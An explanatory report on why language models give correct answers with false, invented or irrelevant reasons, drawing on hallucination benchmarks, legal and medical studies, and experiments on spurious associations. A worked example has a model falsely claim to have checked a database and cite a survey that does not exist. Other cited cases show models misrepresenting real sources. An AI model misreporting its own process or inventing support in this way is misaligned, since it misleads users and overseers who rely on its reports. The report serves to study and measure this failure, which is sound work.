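# False and Unsupported Reasons in Language-Model Explanations of Correct Answers

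## How a correct answer can come with false reasons

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When asked a question, they usually give an answer and some reasons for it. A correct answer may come with a wrong date, a reference to a study that nobody carried out, or a true but irrelevant remark.

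This is less strange than it sounds once one looks at how a model writes. The unit is the token, which is a word or part of a word. At each step the model takes the text so far, including the user's question, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It does so with a very large set of internal numbers, which its developers have adjusted by training it on a vast quantity of text. The program then picks one token (a setting called temperature governs how much chance enters into the pick), adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole reply, made of tokens t₁ to tₙ, to a question q is therefore a product:

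P(t₁, …, tₙ | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A language model generates its answer and its reasons by the same process. No step in that process checks sentences against facts about the world, unless developers have connected the model to a search engine or another tool and the model uses it.

The *final answer* is the verdict, choice or value that the model gives, judged apart from the reasons offered for it. The *justification* is the text in which the model gives those reasons, and it may come before or after the final answer. Many recent models first write a long step-by-step text, the *chain of thought*, which Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes as a stream of synthetic text that comes before the answer. Text can change the final answer only if it comes first, because the model computes the answer partly from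 the text that precedes it.

### Hallucination

OpenAI's page *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". In the underlying research paper of the same name, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong. Each reply is plausible because it has the right form for a birthday, and a reader who saw only one of them would have no sign that it was wrong.

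In this report, a *hallucination* is a plausible statement by a model that is false or has no basis in its sources. A definition limited to false statements would be a little too narrow, because a model can also write things that no source supports but that are hard to show to be false. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, also include fluent content that external evidence does not support.

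Most definitions of hallucination assume a source of truth without naming it, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) points out, and the choice of source affects what counts as a hallucination. If the task is to summarise a document, the document is the source of truth, and a sentence that contradicts it is a hallucination even if the document is wrong. If the task is to answer a question about whales, the source of truth is zoology. The same paper does not count every wrong answer as a hallucination, because a model may have the facts right and still choose a bad plan. A reply can also contain one or more hallucinations and still end in the right answer.

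### Factuality, support and faithfulness

A justification can be bad in at least three ways. It fails on *factuality* if it contains false claims, on *support* if its claims would not give good reason to accept the answer even if they were true, and on *faithfulness* if it misreports what led the model to its answer.

Researchers distinguished factuality from support fairly early. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) had models of the GPT-3 generation answer questions about short passages and explain their answers. They graded each explanation for factuality, meaning agreement with the passage, and for what they called consistency, a strict form of support in which the explanation entails the answer. In one case, the passage said that a manga series had 24 volumes. The model wrote that the series had 64 chapters, a figure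 from a neighbouring passage about something else, and answered "64", which follows from that false premise. In another, the question was which of two men was older. The model correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808 but named the man born in 1835, which does not follow from those dates.

An explanation can entail a model's answer without agreeing with the passage it is based on. On a set of artificial puzzles, when InstructGPT gave its answer before its explanation, the explanation entailed the answer 95.2% of the time but agreed with the passage only 51.6% of the time. When the explanation came first, the figures were 64.8% and 72.8%. A model that has already given an answer seems to tend to write an explanation that fits it, whether or not the passage supports that explanation. These results come from old models, and even among them, the newer text-davinci-002 gave explanations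 that agreed with the passage 83.2% of the time when it answered first.

Faithfulness is a different standard because it concerns the model, not the subject of the question. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) defines an "explanation" as supporting details about why an answer is correct, which need not be why the model produced it. If a student guessed a result and then looked up a textbook proof, the proof would be an explanation in this sense.

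*Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) took the chains of thought that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had written for factual questions and replaced each with the words "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Compared with answering directly, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. One question asked when Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. The model wrongly answered 2019 without a chain of thought and correctly answered 2018 with one, though the chain did little except restate the question and plan a web search. Filler of similar length also produced 2018, but a single "Let me think." did not. The extra computation seems to have led to the correct answer, more or less regardless of what the text said. Real chains of thought did better overall than filler, so their content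 often does matter, but a reader cannot tell from the text alone when it does.

### A worked example

The reply below is constructed for illustration. Suppose that someone asks a model, with no tools connected to it, whether a whale is a mammal, and it writes:

> Yes, a whale is a mammal. Whales nurse their young. Linnaeus classed them as mammals in 1735. The Hartwell Marine Survey found that 87% of biologists agree. Whales live in family groups. I checked a taxonomy database.

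The final answer is correct. The sentence about nursing is true and directly relevant, because feeding the young on milk is part of what "mammal" means. In *Are Whales Fish?*, the philosopher Dupré accepts a similar definition that also includes warm blood, hair and a four-chambered heart. But he argues that being mammals is no reason to deny that whales are fish, since "fish" is a loose everyday word that once covered whales, and some mammals might also be fish. Whether or not he is right about fish, whether a claim gives support depends on the answer it is offered for, so a fact that settles one question can be irrelevant to another.

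Even this good reason may be unfaithful. A model could well answer "yes" because the sentence "Whales are mammals" is so common in its training text, then add the milk because people usually mention it next. The justification would be true and would support the answer, but it would give a false account of how the model reached it.

The date is false. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus published the first edition of his *Systema Naturae* in 1735, but that edition classified whales as fish, so the sentence reverses his position at the time. *When Whales Became Mammals* (Romero, 2012) dates the change to the tenth edition, of 1758, in which Linnaeus introduced the term Mammalia. The entry *Cete* in that edition describes whales as an order of mammals with blowholes on top of the head and a horizontal tail. If the date were changed to 1758, the sentence would be true and would offer modest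 support, because it rests on the authority of one naturalist.

The claim about the Hartwell Marine Survey fails on factuality because no such survey exists. Unlike the date, it can't be corrected and has to be removed. Its logic is still sound, because if the survey did exist, agreement among most biologists would be a decent reason for a layperson to accept the answer, though it would be very surprising if one biologist in eight disagreed. The claim could also be faithful. If the model had written it before the answer, and its presence in the text had raised the probability of "yes", then the invented survey would be part of what led the model to that answer.

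The claim that whales live in family groups is the reverse case. It is loosely true, since killer whales and sperm whales do. But geese and termites also live in family groups, and many mammals are solitary, so a person who knew nothing else about whales could not conclude from this fact that they are mammals. The claim may still be a faithful report of how the model reached its answer, if its "yes" depended partly on families and mammals often being mentioned together in its training text.

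The last sentence is about the model itself. With no database connected, the model checked nothing, so the sentence misreports the process and fails on factuality as well as faithfulness. To discover this, one would need to know which tools the system had and whether it used them, which no book about whales would reveal. If there had been a database and a recorded look-up, the same words would have been true, faithful and a good reason to accept the answer. Gekhman and colleagues report a similar problem in practice, though planning a search is not the same as claiming to have done one. They found that Gemini's chains of thought often contained plans for searches even though search was switched off.

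### Two things that "statistical artifact" can suggest

The invented 87% in the whale reply is a hallucinated fact, like the made-up survey and the wrong date. It is not a "statistical artifact", although the phrase might seem to fit because the model made up a statistic.

The other sense concerns the statistics of the training text. A *spurious association* is a pattern in that text that helps to predict words but has no bearing on whether the conclusion is true. Writing about whales mentions pods and families as well as mammals, so a model that has learned to predict such writing will tend to put these words near each other. It may then give living in families as a reason that whales are mammals. From here on, *statistical artifact* means an irrelevant detail that a model gives as a reason because of such an association. The detail can be true, and it need not contain any numbers. The remark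 about family groups in the whale reply may be an example, but a single reply cannot prove that the association produced it.

### Why marking the final answer misses all of this

Developers commonly test and train models by comparing the final answer with an answer key. The score R(q, y) depends on the question q and the final answer y, but not on the justification r, so any two replies to the same question with the same final answer get the same score. The whale reply, with its false date, non-existent survey and imaginary database, scores the same as a bare "yes" or a "yes" with an impeccable justification. The score doesn't depend on whether the justification meets any of the three standards. Similarly, a mathematical solution can get full marks for a correct result that it reached by unsound steps.

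Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, give an example in which a model correctly answers "Mount Everest" after writing, and then retracting, that Everest is in Arizona and 3,000 metres tall. They tested six open models on two sets of factual questions and found that roughly 25% to 55% of the sentences in the chains of thought contained a false fact, depending on the model and the questions. An automatic checker made those judgements, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but a model with a respectable accuracy score could make this many false statements without lowering that score.

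The Gekhman experiments measured more directly how often a correct answer follows a false fact. Of the chains of thought that contained at least one false fact, 26.4% still ended in a correct answer on one set of questions and 32.2% on the other, compared with 41.4% and 71.1% of chains whose facts were all found to be correct. Chains with false facts were less likely to end in a correct answer, but many still did, and an answer key cannot distinguish those correct answers from the rest.

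When a score that ignores false facts serves as the reward in training, the model becomes more likely to repeat everything in a high-scoring reply, including the false facts. Atmakuru and Goyal tested this by turning false facts from rewarded replies into multiple-choice questions and giving them to later versions of the model. The models' rate of choosing the false fact rose by 4.83 percentage points on average, compared with 0.17 points for false facts from questions outside the training set, which had earned no reward. It made almost no difference whether the model had retracted the false fact in the original reply.

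Developers have understandable reasons for marking only answers. An answer key is cheap and quick to apply. Marking the reasons means splitting the text into separate claims, deciding what would verify each one, and paying for the checks, which gets expensive when the chain of thought is long. It also takes a different skill from marking answers. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) includes a test designed to isolate that skill, called "Right for Wrong Reason". One model must answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation, without hinting that anything is wrong. A model acting as evaluator must then judge whether the reasoning is incorrect despite the correct answer. An evaluator that checked only the answer would pass all of these replies.

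## Invented facts, figures and sources in explanations

Studies of real systems have found most of the faults seen in the whale reply, along with some that are harder to notice. Besides true but irrelevant remarks, they report about six kinds of false or unsupported claim: invented entities and events, invented figures, sources that do not exist, claims wrongly attributed to real sources, details added to the user's own material, and opinions restated as fact. These differ mostly in how much work it takes to catch them.

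Someone who knows the field can easily catch some invented events. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested research tools that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell to lawyers. One of them, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, wrote that a later Nebraska case had reversed *Millbrook v. United States*, a US Supreme Court decision. No such reversal happened, and a state court has no power to reverse the US Supreme Court on federal law. The false detail may also come from the user's question. When the researchers asked LexisNexis's tool, Lexis+ AI, for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered a real case that another judge had decided.

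A model can invent a false figure, as in the chain of thought described above that gave Everest's height as 3,000 metres, or repeat one from the question. Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, asked GPT-4 about a trial in patients who had both HIV and a fungal form of meningitis, and their question misdated the trial to 2010. GPT-4 correctly replied that more patients died when HIV treatment began within two weeks. It also repeated the wrong year in its prose, although the reference it gave underneath had the correct year, 2014. A reader with no medical knowledge could have caught the error by comparing the two dates.

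Readers have to search for a cited source to find out that it does not exist. In another of Schwartz and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 wrongly recommended a class of antifungal drugs called echinocandins for the infection histoplasmosis, and cited a series of patient cases that it had made up. They also report a study of radiology questions in which only 13.7% of GPT-3.5's references were both authentic and relevant. Sometimes a model invents only part of a source. The Westlaw tool attributed a statement about deadlines to a nonexistent paragraph of Rule 4007 of the Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure. The rule itself is real, so a search for its number would have falsely reassured a reader.

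When a model misreports a real source, the reader has to open the source to find the error. GPT-4 cited World Health Organization guidelines to support starting HIV treatment early in these meningitis patients, but the guidelines strongly advise against it. The Westlaw tool wrote that the Supreme Court had established in *Robers v. United States* that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the loan money, but the Court had held the opposite.

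Models can also add unsupported claims when explaining material that the user supplied. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, gave three AI tools a collection of news articles, legal documents and academic papers. The tools added claims with no basis in the text, such as that an article was "written for a general audience". Similar additions are possible wherever a model explains data. Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, had models infer from household sensors what a person was doing, and told them not to add inferences that the data did not directly support. One of their sample inputs covers 16 seconds in which the phone rings and the person moves their hands and stands near the medicines. If the person was answering the phone, a model could correctly say so but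 add that they had just taken a tablet, which nothing in the data shows.

Finally, a model may state someone's claim as fact without saying who made it. In tests by Hagar and colleagues, a model turned a senator's view about the dangers of TikTok, voiced at a hearing, into an uncontested statement. The Westlaw tool similarly wrote that a court had recognised players' full intellectual property rights in what they created in the online game Second Life, when the court was only describing what the game's owner, the defendant, had announced. Such claims may be true, but the documents show only that someone made them.

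### Why a suitable citation can hide a false detail

Someone who receives a reference will probably check that it exists and deals with the right subject. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that would pass both checks. A model wrote that SimpleQA, a set of factual questions for testing language models, covers diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge", and cited the paper that introduced the set. The paper is real, the citation is accurate, and the rest of the sentence is correct. But the claim about time-sensitive knowledge is false, because SimpleQA's questions were deliberately chosen to have answers that should not change over time.

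Fan and colleagues built their benchmark, HalluHard, to find errors like this. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two replies, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three replies. Outside programming, every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim, so that the checker has a specific source to look up.

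The checking is automatic. A language model first splits each reply into single claims, each with its reference. Another searches the web for evidence, in up to five rounds, and fetches the full text of promising pages and PDFs. A program selects the passages closest to the claim, up to about 1,500 words. The judging model then decides whether the reference is real and correctly cited, and whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that fail. An older checker called SAFE reads only the short snippets that a search engine returns, so it can reject a true claim whose evidence lies deep in a document, or accept a false one because a snippet seems to support it.

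HalluHard's standard is strict. For legal cases, a reference fails if a single year or page number is wrong, and a claim that the source supports only in part fails on content. The judge also makes mistakes. Two postgraduates checked more than 120 claims by hand, and the judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of content. The exact rates are therefore somewhat uncertain, but errors on that scale would not account for the results.

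Without web search, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an average hallucination rate of 60.0% across the four subjects, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in its thinking mode, had 53.8%. With search, the averages fell to 30.2% and 38.2%, although GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%. The averages mix two units, because for programming the researchers counted whole replies and looked for invented packages and functions instead of citations.

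The research questions show most clearly which errors search fixes and which it does not. For these questions, Fan and colleagues report the overall hallucination rate and the rate of bad references. Subtracting the second from the first gives the rate of claims that cite a correct reference for something it does not support.

| Model, on research questions | All hallucinated claims | Bad reference | Good reference, unsupported content |
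|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | 75.3% | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, with search | 52.6% | 6.4% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 84.0% | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 29.6% | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Search removed most of the bad references from both models' replies, but for GPT-5.2 it barely changed the share of claims that misreport a correctly cited source. With search on, such claims made up nearly nine in ten of its remaining hallucinations, and a reader who only checked that each paper existed would have missed them. Opus 4.5 did much better, perhaps partly because it cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so a model could get a paper's title and authors right from a search result and still have to guess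 what the paper contains.

In all three subjects that required citations, hallucination rates rose from the first reply in a conversation to the third. A model's input includes its earlier replies, along with any sources it invented in them. On research questions, the models repeated about 4% to 20% of the bad references from their first replies in later ones.

HalluHard scores the claims and citations in a reply but does not record whether the final answer is right. One of its legal questions concerns a mechanic on trial for assault, who had told a witness the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Whether the witness's testimony is admissible has a right answer, but the benchmark does not check whether the model reached it. The rates therefore show that false support is common in detailed, cited replies to hard questions, but not how often it accompanies a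 correct answer.

The newest models in these results date from December 2025. *HALC-Bench*, a narrower test by the industry analyst Dilmegani, updated in August 2026, covers later ones. Its 204 questions test whether a model will make up evidence for a metric that does not appear in a long document. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, scored 100%, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. Several 2026 models, then, rarely invent a missing metric when they have the document. This error is easier to avoid than misdescribing a real paper. The test is also weak evidence about correct answers with false reasons, because a model that makes up the metric has presumably got the question wrong as well.

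### Unsupported descriptions of supplied documents

Hagar and colleagues looked for hallucinations in chatbots' answers to questions about documents supplied by the user. They used 300 documents of the kind a reporter might collect about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. Their five questions ranged from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a very specific one about particular court cases. In the summer of 2025, they put each question to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM with 10, 100 or all 300 documents supplied. ChatGPT accepted only 100 documents, so it gave 10 responses, while the other two gave 15 each. One of the researchers then read all 40 responses sentence by sentence and marked the hallucinations.

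Twelve of the 40 responses (30%) contained at least one such error. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% (two of 15 responses) for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its responses. With so few responses, the gap could be partly luck. The researchers treat their figures as a guide to the types of error, not as precise rates.

The researchers started from an existing classification of hallucinations, with categories such as misstated numbers and mistakes about time, but almost all the errors they found ended up under "miscellaneous". Most were unsupported descriptions of a document's purpose or audience, or opinions stated without attribution, so a journalist who checked only the names, dates and figures would have missed most of the problems. Several responses also contained fabricated quotations, and in one ChatGPT presented a TikTok ban as American lawmakers' response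 in kind to Chinese policy, an idea that does not appear in the document it cited.

These errors vary in seriousness. A needless remark that an article is for general readers does little harm to an argument about national security. Leaving out the senator's name does more harm, because the reader can no longer tell a politician's opinion from an established fact. The researchers graded about two-thirds of the hallucinations as worse than mild.

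This study does not separate right from wrong final answers either. The researchers marked individual sentences, and a question about the main arguments for a ban has no single correct answer. The study does show that a response can name the right people and cases but describe them in ways the documents do not support.

### Correct answers with false support in law and medicine

Magesh and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, to avoid any suspicion that they had picked the questions the tools answered badly. In the spring of 2024 they put the questions to Lexis+ AI, to two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI) and, for comparison, to GPT-4 without any legal database. The commercial tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches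 a database for relevant documents and gives them to the model along with the question. Vendors had advertised this as a way to avoid or even eliminate hallucinations.

The researchers graded every response by hand, first for correctness and then, if it was correct, for its use of sources. A correct response is "grounded" if its key claims cite relevant legal documents that support them, "ungrounded" if those claims have no citations, and "misgrounded" if it cites a source that does not support them or does not apply. In their example, the question is whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. A "yes" that cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that settled the matter, is grounded, while a "yes" that cites *Miranda v. Arizona* is misgrounded because that case does not support the claim. The researchers count a response as a hallucination if it is incorrect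 or misgrounded, so a correct answer that makes a false claim about its source is a hallucination.

By this definition, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about 17% of the questions and Westlaw's tool on about 33%. GPT-4 hallucinated more often than all three. Ask Practical Law AI's rate makes it look slightly more reliable than it was, because it gave incomplete responses to more than 60% of the questions and so had fewer chances to hallucinate. Westlaw's tool had more chances because its responses were longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. The test used 2024 products, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon afterward.

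But the headline rates combine incorrect and misgrounded responses, so they do not show how often a right answer came with a false citation. The researchers also count any response that contains a factual error as "incorrect". Under that rule, the whale reply would be incorrect because of its false date, even though it is right that a whale is a mammal. Some responses with the right verdict may therefore be counted as incorrect, in which case even a separate figure for misgrounded responses would undercount correct answers with false support.

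The most direct evidence comes from medicine. Sarink, Bakker, Anas and Yusuf, in *A study on the performance of ChatGPT in infectious diseases clinical consultation* (2023), gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, the details of real patients in the Netherlands and compared its advice with that of the specialists who had seen them. The study covered 40 consultations, and the researchers rated the chatbot's advice from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (full agreement with the specialist), as Fischer describes in *2024 Resolution* (2024). The advice averaged 2.8 overall, with 3.3 for patients with bacteria or fungi in the blood but only 1.3 for infections of bone or artificial joints.

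According to Schwartz and colleagues, the Dutch team found that "even correct advice was often supported by misrepresented evidence". Here the advice is the final answer and the evidence is its justification. A doctor who followed the correct advice might have treated that patient properly, but could treat the next patient wrongly by relying on the misrepresented evidence.

Neither Schwartz and colleagues nor Fischer reports how many correct recommendations came with misrepresented evidence, so the rate behind "often" is unknown. The advice scored 2.8 on average, so a good part of it was not fully correct, and the finding must rest on fewer than 40 cases. The model is several generations old. The study shows that correct medical advice can come with misrepresented evidence, but measuring how often this happens in current models would require a study that grades the advice and the evidence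 separately.

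## Associations from training text offered as reasons

The remark about family groups in the whale reply was roughly true but did not support the answer. A model could learn such a reason from accurate training text.

### How a spurious association forms

Suppose the training text includes 200 short passages that each describe an animal and then classify it. Writers mention family life more often when the animal is a mammal, perhaps because elephants and whales make good stories. The counts below are invented. The top two rows describe the passages, and the bottom two describe the animals in a quiz later given to the model.

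| | Mammal | Not a mammal | Share that are mammals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that mention family groups | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Passages that do not | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Quiz animals that live in family groups | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Quiz animals that do not | 80 | 20 | 80% |

In pretraining, the first stage of training, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that came next in the text more probable. Without using mentions of family groups, a model would do best by giving "mammal" a probability of 60% every time, since 120 of the 200 passages are about mammals. With that cue, it can give 90% in the passages that mention family groups and 30% in the others. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token, and using the cue cuts the average penalty from about 0.67 to 0.47, so training strengthens the link between family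 groups and "mammal". The penalty would fall by the same amount if living in families were part of the definition of a mammal, so training strengthens the link whether it is a good reason or only reflects what people like to write about.

The association also works in reverse, so a model asked why a whale is a mammal may write about families right after "because", where a reader expects evidence.

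Such a reason can go unnoticed when the answers are usually right. In the quiz, a model that answers "yes, because it lives in family groups" about the group-living animals is right 80 times out of 100. But "yes" would be right just as often for the solitary ones, because the quiz is mostly mammals, so the reason doesn't make the answers more accurate. In a quiz full of geese and termites, the same reasoning would fail badly.

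Models do not reliably make this comparison even when they have the numbers. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) gave three models 1,000 invented medical scenarios in which patients recovered equally often with and without a treatment. On a scale from 0 (not effective) to 100, GPT-4o mini rated the treatments 75.7 on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33.1. These models are older, and they may have rated the treatments above 0 only because they avoid the ends of a scale.

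Mai, Shao and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026). In one task, the models chose between two companies with the same proportion of good news, 16 reports out of 24 and 8 out of 12. Most models favoured the company with more reports, which Mai and colleagues count as seeing a pattern that is not there. This interpretation seems a little harsh, since 16 out of 24 is slightly firmer evidence than 8 out of 12. Both of the paper's experiments put the evidence in the prompt, so they test how models judge a link, not how they learn one from training text.

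### Cues in older datasets

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) examines datasets for a task in which a system decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or leaves it open. Paid workers wrote the second sentences to fit a given label, and they often used "nobody" for contradictions and vague words like "outdoors" for entailments. A simple classifier given only the second sentence chose the right label about 67% of the time on one dataset, compared with about a third for guessing. Because the right label depends on both sentences, the classifier had no sound basis for its answers even when they were correct.

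McCoy, Yao and colleagues argued more broadly in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the right answer is a probable piece of text, even on tasks where probability is irrelevant. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was unlikely. In 2024 the same group found that o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length, did much better but was still sensitive to probability. Two experiments from 2025 controlled how strongly two things went together in a model's training text, which neither line of work had done.

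### The surname experiment

In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people. Each had a first name, middle name, surname and six attributes: date of birth, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. They trained small models from scratch on texts about 10,000 of these people, with 50 differently worded texts for each person. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of those 10,000.

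The researchers linked each surname to particular attribute values and controlled the strength of the link with a number, ρ, between 0 and 1. With probability ρ, a person received the value linked to their surname. Otherwise, the value was a random pick from all K possibilities, which could also land on the linked value. The chance that someone with a given surname has the linked value is therefore

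P(linked value | surname) = ρ + (1 − ρ)/K

With 100 possible birth cities and ρ = 0.9, this would be 90.1%. The texts contain no errors, so any false statement comes from how the model uses accurate data.

To test whether software could spot hallucinations, the team changed the middle names of 2,000 people from the training set, creating people who did not exist. They asked the models where both the real and the altered people were born. Any city the models gave for an altered person was a hallucination. As ρ rose, the models more often answered with the birthplace linked to the altered person's surname.

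The detectors used several signals, including how evenly the model spread its probability over possible tokens and patterns in its internal activity. Some worked well when ρ was 0, but their performance dropped sharply as ρ approached 0.9. With a strong link, the surname alone is enough to make the model confident, whether or not the person appeared in its training text. The same thing happened when the researchers added the invented people to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable internal numbers).

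Training the models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues added examples of this response to the training data, then tested models of about 100 million to 1 billion parameters on 5,000 known and 5,000 unknown people with similar names. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer about known people. Most of the lost accuracy on known people came from needless refusals. The models apparently became worse at telling the two groups apart, and the larger ones did no better.

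Nobody can set ρ for existing models, so the researchers estimated the strength of an association from Wikipedia. They divided the number of articles that mention both the question's subject and the model's answer by the number that mention either. One question was which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model gave the Association for Computing Machinery. The ratio for "computer scientist" and the wrong society was 0.0785, about eight times the ratio for the correct one.

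Across the questions in SimpleQA, four models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, gave more confident and more consistent answers where the overlap was higher. Some of that confidence may be justified, since names that share many articles often belong together. More worryingly, most detectors tested on two smaller open models did barely better than chance in the group of questions with the highest overlap.

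All of this evidence concerns short answers. Wang and colleagues did not ask the models to explain themselves, so extending the result to justifications is an inference. For factual claims, the inference is fairly safe because the same process produces both answers and reasons. The experiment does not show how often this happens in justifications, or how often the final answer is still right when it does.

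### Why high confidence does not help

Wang and colleagues also explain the failure mathematically, in a much simpler setting. Each input x is a point on a sphere with a label of +1 or −1. In one region, which covers a share of roughly ρ, the label follows the point's position 99% of the time. In the rest, the label is a coin toss. The best prediction for a new point is its average label:

- where +1 is usual: 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1) = 0.98
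- where −1 is usual: −0.98
- where the label is a coin toss: 0

The size of the model's output, |f(x)|, is used as its confidence, and a detector flags outputs with confidence below a threshold τ. Ideally, the detector would accept points from the training set, which the model has learned, and flag new points, where the model is guessing. It works in the coin-toss region, because the model's output for a new point is close to 0. But in the region with the strong pattern, the output for a new point approaches 0.98 or −0.98 as the training set grows, so a detector with any fixed threshold below 0.98 ends up accepting the guess.

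The theorem covers certain forms of kernel regression, a method that predicts a point's label from the labels of similar training points. It assumes that the model fits every training example and still predicts well on new ones. A model can avoid the problem by treating no two points as similar, so that it outputs 0 for every new point. Its guesses would then be easy to detect, but it would have learned nothing beyond its training examples. Very wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel regression under some conditions, so the result is suggestive for language models but does not prove anything about GPT-5.

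In this setting, a confidence of 0.98 is appropriate because a guess in the patterned region is right 99% of the time. The mistake is presenting a good guess as knowledge. Similarly, if ρ is 0.9, a surname is a decent reason to guess where a real person was born, but it does not establish the birthplace. About one guess in ten will be wrong, and the model's confidence will be no lower for those guesses.

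### Sentence structure as a cue

Misleading cues can be grammatical patterns as well as words. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested whether models link a subject area to a grammatical pattern, meaning a sequence of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. They took pairs of related names, such as Paris and France, from a database built from Wikipedia, and gave each kind of relation its own pattern, such as "Common knowledge suggests that X typically pairs with Y". They then trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on 21,606 sentences built this way.

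In the test, the model had to supply the second name. Sometimes the sentence used the pattern that belonged to that relation in training, and sometimes it used a pattern from another subject area. The researchers also varied the words. They used synonyms, opposites ("Common ignorance suggests that X rarely connects to Y"), random words with the same parts of speech, and paraphrases with a different structure. These are the results for the largest model, with 13 billion parameters, in its instruction-tuned version:

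| Wording | Correct with its usual pattern | Correct with another area's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Opposites | 93% | 56% |
| Paraphrase | 84% | 50% |
| Random words | 13% | 24% |

Reversing the meaning had almost no effect on accuracy as long as the pattern stayed the same, while changing the pattern cut accuracy by about half. The smaller models showed similar drops on the training wording. Shaib and colleagues report that a model answered "France" to the nonsense question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", but the low scores for random words suggest that such answers are not typical.

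The test is slightly unfair to the models because the training sentences were deliberately vague, so their pattern was often the only clue to which relation the researchers meant. Given a sentence about the United Kingdom in a pattern from another area, one model gave the plausible answer "England" instead of the expected "London".

The researchers also tested models they had not trained. On a task of judging the mood of tweets, with words replaced by synonyms, OLMo-2-7B was 85% accurate on its usual grammatical patterns and 48% accurate on others, while GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%. But in this test a pattern counted as "usual" if the model had already answered correctly with it, so some of the gap would appear even without any link to grammar. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o result speculative because they could not confirm that its training included this data. They did not study reasoning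 models, which write a long chain of thought before answering.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) studied a related problem by asking reasoning models to predict students' grades from details of their lives. Hours of study predicted grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but predicted grades less well. Longer reasoning can therefore make a model rely more on a plausible but weak association. This did not happen in every model, and showing the models a few students with their real grades largely corrected it.

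Like the surname study, these experiments mainly measure answers. If a grammatical pattern led a model to answer "France", the model would be unlikely to mention grammar in its justification and more likely to write about geography, but neither study tests this inference.

### Associations stated as reasons

Research on social stereotypes gives more direct evidence, because several teams have examined the models' reasoning. Many of them use BBQ, a set of questions that often leave out the information needed to answer. In one, a grandfather and granddaughter are trying to book an Uber, and the question is which of them was not comfortable using the phone. Nothing in the text indicates which, so the correct answer is "unknown".

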